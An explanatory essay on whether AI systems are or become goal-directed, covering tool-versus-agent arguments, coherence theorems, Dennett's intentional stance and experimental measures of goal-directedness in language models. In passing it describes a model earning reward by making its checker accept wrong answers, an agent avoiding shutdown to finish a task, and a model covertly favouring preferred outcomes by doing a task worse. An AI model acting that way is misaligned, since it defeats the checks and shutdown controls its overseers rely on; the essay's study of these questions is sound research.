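Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a "tool AI", which only provides information, will think less well than an "agent AI", which acts. Good reasoning involves many choices, such as which part of a problem to examine, how long to spend on it, which data to learn from and which experiment to run next.

Suppose a cable is broken in one of its 1,000 sections, and an engineer can test whether a signal reaches any chosen joint. By using each result to choose the next joint, the engineer can halve the possibilities every time and find the break in 10 tests. An engineer who has to choose all the joints in advance needs 999 to be certain of finding it. Gwern gives similar examples from medical trials, which can often stop early if the researchers look at results as they arrive.

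Gwern also offers a proof, described in the essay as trivial, that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always choose only to answer. But this proves only that the best possible agent is no worse than the best possible tool, not how much better agents are or that developers can train them as easily. Gwern does add that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is pointless.

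A predictor does have to choose what to compute, but that differs from trying to change the world. A program that decides which joint to test next has a narrow goal, to find the break, and has no use for money or influence. Bengio and colleagues allow the complete system to search databases and run calculations, but only to answer the present question more accurately. For any learned part that selects these steps, they require that success be defined as better prediction and not as some effect in the world.

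Reward training on mathematics problems suggests that a predictor could learn to use long calculations well without gaining a stake in what its answers cause. Such training already teaches models this skill, and the right answer to a problem doesn't depend on what the model writes. But the approach works only while the model can't interfere with whatever checks its answers. Otherwise, it could also earn the reward by making the checker accept a wrong answer.

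Gwern would reply that there is no sharp line between a system's own thinking and its surroundings. A navigation service only calculates routes, but thousands of drivers follow them and change the traffic it predicts. Experiments make the line even harder to draw, and a system that may only read existing records has to wait for people to run them. That restriction should matter little in mathematics and much more in, say, developing new drugs.

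### Why people turn tools into agents

Even if a predictor without goals could think as well as an agent, people might still turn it into one. Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes at length, argued for tools in 2011 using the example of Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal that would lead it to trick the driver into accepting that route. An agent could do the same calculation and then drive the car. Since programmers can separate the calculation from the action, Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps by default.

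Gwern answers that people want to reach their destination, not just get directions. Having a person approve every step is also slow. If approval takes up half the decision time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. People also stop adding much as the programs improve. In chess tournaments where humans and computers played as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

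*Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool may recommend turning it into an agent. Even a tool that wants nothing could correctly answer, when asked for the cheapest way to run a factory, that its owner should connect it to the machines, because it is one of the most useful resources the owner has.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues by contrast that very advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a limited task, instead of one agent with long-term aims. One service might design a bridge, another check the design for faults and a third estimate the cost, while people decide whether to build it. Developing better AI could itself be a set of such tasks. An organisation could then have superhuman abilities without any part of it having a lasting goal of its own.

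Drexler's proposal shows that Gwern's choice between a passive tool and an independent agent is too narrow, since a service can act within a limited task. But the pressure to join services together remains. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated", so the services model doesn't claim that nobody will build agents. The essay also argues that tools are probably key components of safe AI, but that anyone who can build a safe agent from them can probably use the same methods to build an unsafe one.

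*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the commercial point more bluntly, saying that companies are trying to make AI act independently because their customers want it to. It also argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. That is plausible for systems trained on the results of their actions, but GPT-3 became more effective than earlier models through more training on prediction alone. The commercial argument doesn't depend on this claim about training. It concerns what people will build, so it could be right even if intelligence doesn't require goals.

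Bengio largely accepts the commercial argument. He told Wiblin that people want agents, and that after building a predictor to check other systems, LawZero plans to build an agent from it. A program would query the predictor for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, then choose an action with a high probability. The agent would have a represented goal, but the user would have stated it. Bengio believes the same kind of mathematics can provide similar guarantees for this agent, though the 2026 paper does not settle the question.

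Choosing actions this way requires a more reliable predictor than answering questions does. Suppose 10,000 possible plans are all seriously harmful, and the predictor mistakenly rates one in a thousand of them as safe. It will almost certainly reject a single plan picked at random. But a program that searches all 10,000 will find about ten that pass, even though the predictor's errors are neither deliberate nor coordinated. If harmful shortcuts achieve the user's goal most efficiently, the program will choose them over safer plans.

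## What describing behaviour as goal-directed adds

The user of LawZero's planned agent would type in its goal, so people could read it. A trained network usually contains no written statement of its goals, so observers have to infer them from its behaviour. Some AI safety researchers thought they could skip this inference, because mathematics seemed to show that any sufficiently intelligent system would act as if it had a goal.

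### Every behaviour maximises some utility

Coherence arguments show mathematically what an agent can lose if its preferences are inconsistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Starting with an apple, this person will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. Under the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent that avoids every such loss must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A very intelligent agent would presumably avoid these losses, so it seemed to follow that it would pursue goals, and would therefore want money, power and its own survival.

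Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that this doesn't follow. Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches to the left, then to the right, then to the right again. We can define a utility function over complete histories $h$:

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot does in } h \text{ exactly what it in fact does} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot gets a utility of 1, the maximum, so it is a perfect maximiser. A robot that twitched to the left three times would be a perfect maximiser of a different function. There are eight possible sequences of three twitches, and knowing that a robot maximises *some* utility function doesn't rule out any of them.

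So the argument fails at the step from "coherent" to "goal-directed". If every possible behaviour is coherent, and twitching on the floor is not goal-directed, then coherence isn't enough to make a system goal-directed. It isn't enough to make one dangerous either, since the twitching robot has no use for money. Shah added that in a world without uncertainty, the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and nobody should expect to derive a machine's desire for power from such a ranking. Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, but didn't think a theorem proved they would.

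The axioms don't restrict what an agent may want, so they don't rule out the robot's utility function, however absurd it seems. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. This person has spent money to end up where they started, but nobody has exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

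Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, considered ruling out such cases by requiring preferences to be about the state of the world at one moment. A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco would then be incoherent. But this rule also excludes reasonable goals, such as writing a book that somebody will read every year for the next thousand years, because the state of the world at any one moment need not contain a record of whether that happened.

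The rule also never quite applies, because the traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the journey. An observer has to decide that these differences don't matter, and no theorem determines which differences do. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor basis for predicting real systems and that an informal, openly subjective notion of goal-directedness would be better.

### When a goal is the best description

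Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought that, although we can describe anything as a maximiser, this is the best way to predict the behaviour of only some systems. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" again and again. We could also write one that models the whole universe, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one with the highest utility. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. We would also have to watch the robot first to find out which history has a utility of 1, so we couldn't use the utility function to predict anything in advance.

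Someone could work out a chess program's next move by following its code with pencil and paper, but they would usually do better to ask what a player who wanted to win would do.

Shah replied that this standard depends too much on the observer. Many of Shah's relatives talk about their laptops as if the laptops had goals, and that may be the best model these people have, but they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to defining goals by what is convenient for a particular person, but it is weaker against Fernandez's other version of the standard, under which a system counts as goal-directed if the *shortest* program that predicts it treats it as a maximiser. The shortest program doesn't depend on what a laptop's owner knows about computers. It does depend on the programming language, but for any two languages the lengths differ by at most a fixed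 amount.

### Does coherence push systems towards goals?

Grace thinks Shah's result is correct but leaves out probability. Even if coherence allows every behaviour, it could make some much more likely than others. And whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences it really has, not on those an observer could invent for it.

In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had for $5. An observer could suppose that the program simply likes this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each decision, it is wasting something it wants, which gives it a reason to change. Its makers have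 a similar reason to change it, and less wasteful competitors may replace it.

Grace expects such changes to be small and mostly in one direction. A creature that sometimes swaps a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes insists on fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of swaps. It will then make fewer trades that cancel each other out, and get more of what it wants. Pressure towards coherence should therefore usually make behaviour more goal-directed too.

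Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, a system will reform itself only if it can detect the conflict in its preferences, would lose enough from it to make reform worthwhile, treats that loss as a reason to change, and can alter those preferences. The gym program could also adopt a crude rule, such as never accepting a discount after an upgrade, and remain inconsistent in everything else. Grace points out that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

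Ngo's more basic objection was that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have preferences apart from its behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a video game. Health points relate to something real, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers.

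Grace tried to show that internal preferences are real by describing two parked cars. In one, the couple are happy to stay. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second is more likely to drive off. The example shows that internal conflicts can matter before they affect behaviour, but it doesn't show how to find them in a network. Researchers have found an internal aim in one small case, the rhyming experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

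Shah agreed with Grace that pressure towards coherence could make a system with weak or conflicting goals pursue them strongly, but did not accept that it could give goals to an intelligent system that had none. Shah's examples of systems that may not care about anything were GPT-3 and expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. Grace agreed that this pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals.

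Training could supply the missing step. If developers reward a system for its results, it earns less reward when it runs in circles, so training will tend to remove that habit. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from agents with a lot of reward training, and Shah has become more inclined to expect it as deep reinforcement learning has looked more promising. But the argument depends on how developers train a system, so it doesn't show that intelligence itself requires goals, and it doesn't apply to a base model.

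### The intentional stance

Fernandez's standard resembles one that the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, illustrated with a chess computer. An opponent can try to predict its next move in three ways:

- From the *physical stance*, the opponent works out what its circuits will do from the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle but take far too long. It is still the right method for predicting breakdowns, such as what will happen if the machine isn't plugged in.
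- From the *design stance*, the opponent follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works.
- From the *intentional stance*, the opponent assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, and asks which move would be most rational.

In 1971, Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational player.

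We also predict what animals will do from their goals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain. The prediction depends on what the mouse knows as well as what it wants, since a mouse that hasn't seen the cat may go the other way. This makes the method flexible, perhaps too flexible. When a prediction fails, we usually revise our view of what the animal knew before we stop assuming it is rational, and with enough revisions we could defend the claim that it has almost any goal.

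We therefore have to test an attributed goal on cases we did not use to choose it. Suppose a mouse has learned the way to the cheese through 100 mazes, each with ten junctions where it can turn left or right. A list of its turns takes 1,000 bits and doesn't help us predict its turns in the next maze. "It takes the shortest route to the cheese" describes its route through all 100 and lets us predict its route through the next one. If we move the cheese and the mouse goes to its new location, the goal was worth attributing. If the mouse runs to where the cheese used to be, a description of its habits would have been better, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

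Dennett thought it misplaced to ask whether the chess computer *really* has beliefs and desires, because the answer doesn't change the predictions. The computer's goals are therefore ones we attribute to it, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who could predict humanity's future entirely from physics. If they never saw people as having beliefs and desires, they would still miss patterns in human behaviour that are "perfectly objective". For example, someone who wants to get to work may take the bus, cycle or call a taxi, actions that have little in common physically.

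*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* turns this into a condition, that a goal should unite behaviours which no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but "it wants food" does. By this standard, Sutton's test case, the thermostat, doesn't seem to need a goal, because one mechanism explains everything it does. Saying that it wants the room to be at 65 degrees can even mislead us. If somebody packs ice around the sensor, the heating will stay on however hot the room gets, as the mechanism predicts.

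### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese either to its left or to its right and moves one way or the other. The measurement has four steps:

1. Choose a goal to test and write it as a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
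2. Imagine a whole range of mice that pursue this goal, from one that moves at random to one that never makes a mistake.
3. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one.
4. Calculate how much better its predictions are than guessing.

For a single decision, this gives

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big] + \ln m \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a',s)}}$$

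- $\pi$ is the real mouse's policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the situations it meets and the moves it makes.
- $U(a,s)$ is the expected utility of move $a$ in situation $s$.
- $\pi_\beta$ is the imaginary mouse. If $\beta$ is zero it moves at random, and the larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably it picks the better move. Among all policies that earn the same expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
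- $m$ is the number of possible moves. Guessing gives each move a log probability of $-\ln m$, so adding $\ln m$ measures the improvement over guessing.

Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The imaginary mouse that best predicts it does the same, which requires $\beta = \ln 2$. The average log probability it assigns to the real mouse's moves is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2$, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the real mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0.19 nats.

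| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Average log probability from the best model | Goal-directedness in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that never goes towards the cheese gets the top score because the cheese's location perfectly predicts the mouse's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give this mouse a negative score instead.

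The score measures evidence. If a mouse goes to the cheese ten times out of ten, that result is 1,024 times as probable for a mouse that always wants cheese as for one that moves at random. If it goes eight times out of ten, the result is only about seven times as probable under the best model as under random movement.

Researchers can also use the measure to search for the utility function that best explains a system's behaviour. Shah's construction then becomes a practical problem. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, any deterministic system gets the maximum score, because some function rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility only on things other than the system's actions, such as where the cheese ends up. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little.

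Their measure also gives a system a score of zero for any goal it can't affect. A base model would therefore score zero for every utility function defined only on its training text, which fits Sutton's remark that predicting the next token isn't a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues ran a small test on a grid where an agent had to reach a square beside a cliff while wind sometimes blew it off course. As they made the agent's choices more random, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by extending the target from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the target fell even though the agents were optimal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agents still headed for the nearest target squares.

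The measure can miss a goal that depends on something nobody thought to include. It also describes only the situations in which the system was tested, so testing the agent on CoinRun's original levels would not have shown which goal it had learned. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation could separate true goals from spurious ones, but their measure doesn't do this by itself.

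### Willingness and ability

A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove this effect. Their paper, which Shah co-wrote, defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and abilities for a given goal. The measure is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

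where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the system's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best result possible with the system's own abilities. A score of 1 means that it did as well as it could, which may still be badly.

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked. Each measurement was typically off by about 10%, but averaging nine measurements cuts that error to about 3%. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the full task. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's real towers 17 cm, its score is 2/3.

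Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. No model was clearly fully goal-directed on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then continued without doing so.

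Low goal-directedness was distinct from low ability. In another task, the models had to plan two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, while the program sometimes replaced their actions with random ones or inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower that somebody else had specified but did no better than the others on the full task, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

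The ranking of models was similar across tasks, and mostly matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower after it fell. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not nearly enough to match its ability. These models are old now, so their scores matter less than the demonstration that one can measure effort separately from ability.

"Willingness" may suggest more than the experiments show. Developers often train models to finish quickly and answer briefly, so a model that measures each block only once may be balancing the user's goal against a habit from training. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people saving energy. A model could also fail at the full task because it can't combine skills it can use separately. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that models nearly always had the right general approach, but smaller planning failures are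 still possible.

The two measures can give the same animal different scores. Suppose the mouse can't see the cheese, its nose indicates the right direction 80% of the time, and it always follows its nose. Everitt and colleagues' measure gives it the full score of 1, because it succeeds as often as its nose allows. MacDermott and colleagues' measure depends on what the observer thinks the mouse knows. The same behaviour scores 0.19 if the observer assumes that the mouse knows where the cheese is, and 0.69 if the observer records which way the smell came from.

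### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model somebody has chosen for it, rather than a property of the system itself.

In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, every action leads to the same result. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for cheese can't do better than one wandering about. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero in such cases, and Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get. The zero doesn't seem to be a fault, though, because a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues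 say explicitly that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is no goal.

Their objection about detail is much harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop it being hungry, and it might not come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. An experimenter can test any one of these differences by swapping the cheese for olives or delaying the meal. But there are always more differences to test, and the behaviour seen so far will fit many goals that would lead to different behaviour in some future situation, which for an AI system may be the situation that matters.

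Other agents also complicate the measurement. If two mice compete for the same cheese, a mouse that moves away from it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. To tell which, we must model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside a system doesn't settle every question about its goals either. Different networks may pursue the same goal through different internal processes, and a mouse that finds cheese may be looking for anything yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't directly encode goals, but the experiment supports only a much narrower claim, because the tasks were to sort points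 into groups, which doesn't involve choosing actions for their outcomes. Researchers also usually read a network's activity rather than its raw weights, a method that worked on Othello-GPT.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an observer chooses which goals to test and what to count as cheese. But once the observer has chosen, how well the goal predicts the mouse's next hundred moves is a matter of fact. To call goal-directedness "in the eye of the beholder" is therefore too strong, unless it means only that no single number measures how goal-directed a system is. Their proposal to watch agents in realistic simulations is sensible, though observers will still have to decide which behaviour to look for.

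### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from inside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, a text map of a square grid with walls, and asked it to reach a marked goal one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from completely open to maze-like.

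On open grids, every move the model made was on a shortest path, but in the mazes only 67% were. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. Describing the model as trying to reach the goal square predicts all of this well.

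Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and only one had a key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. That would fit the simulator account, in which the model is partly continuing the kind of text where players collect keys.

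We could explain these runs by adding a second goal of collecting keys, but that goal is worth adding only if it also predicts what the model does in games with different rules. If we add a new goal for every surprising move, we end up with Shah's utility function, which predicts nothing because it fits any behaviour.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activity to find out how it represented its surroundings. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and on average placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. It was less accurate about walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were right according to the map that the probe recovered. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on this map. Many of the model's errors may therefore have come from an imprecise representation of where things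 were, rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

Some wrong moves will also look correct on a wrong map by luck, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal. The probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity contains some information about a plan, but the probe could recover little beyond the next few moves.

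The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than for Othello-GPT. Arghal and colleagues tried to edit the model's representation of its own position or the goal's. Altering one layer at a time had no effect, and the model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once. They call the causal link an open challenge.

### Consistent preferences

Another approach is to have language models choose between many pairs of described outcomes, then look for a utility function that reproduces their choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* and found that such a function fitted the choices of larger models better.

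If a model's choices form a consistent ranking of outcomes, this is unlikely to be chance. A program that chose at random between every pair of ten outcomes would produce a consistent ranking only about once in ten million attempts. But a program that always picked the outcome that comes first in the alphabet would be perfectly consistent without caring about any of them. Making a model choose also produces a ranking even where the model may have no settled preference, and its answers may be predictions of what a person, or a helpful assistant, would say.

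Shah's distinction between having coherent preferences and acting to satisfy them would apply even if a model's ranking were genuine and consistent. One could test whether the model acts on its ranking by giving it an unrelated task in which it can covertly bring about an outcome it ranks highly, but only by doing the task less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias in the coin-toss test is closer to this kind of evidence than any statement of its preferences would be.

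### What the word predicts and what it leaves out

Suppose somebody tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome. If we know it is pursuing this goal, we can predict that it will switch airlines when a price rises, try another website when one stops working, and avoid being shut down before it has paid. We can predict this without knowing how the agent works, even in situations that neither we nor its developers have seen.

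We can't tell from the goal how many websites the agent will check before it settles for a price, or whether it knows that some airlines charge extra for luggage. We also can't tell whether it would lie about the passenger's age to get a discount, or waste time on something irrelevant that looks like progress, as GPT-OSS-20B did with the key. We can't even tell whether the goal is in the prompt or in the weights. These things can matter more for safety than whether the agent has a goal.

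Attributing a goal sometimes makes predictions worse. Someone who thought a base model wanted to minimise its prediction loss would expect it to write detective stories that are as predictable as possible, but it normally introduces new clues and suspects, because detective stories do. Saying that the model continues the text in a likely way is shorter and more accurate, although we may still need goals to predict what its characters will do.
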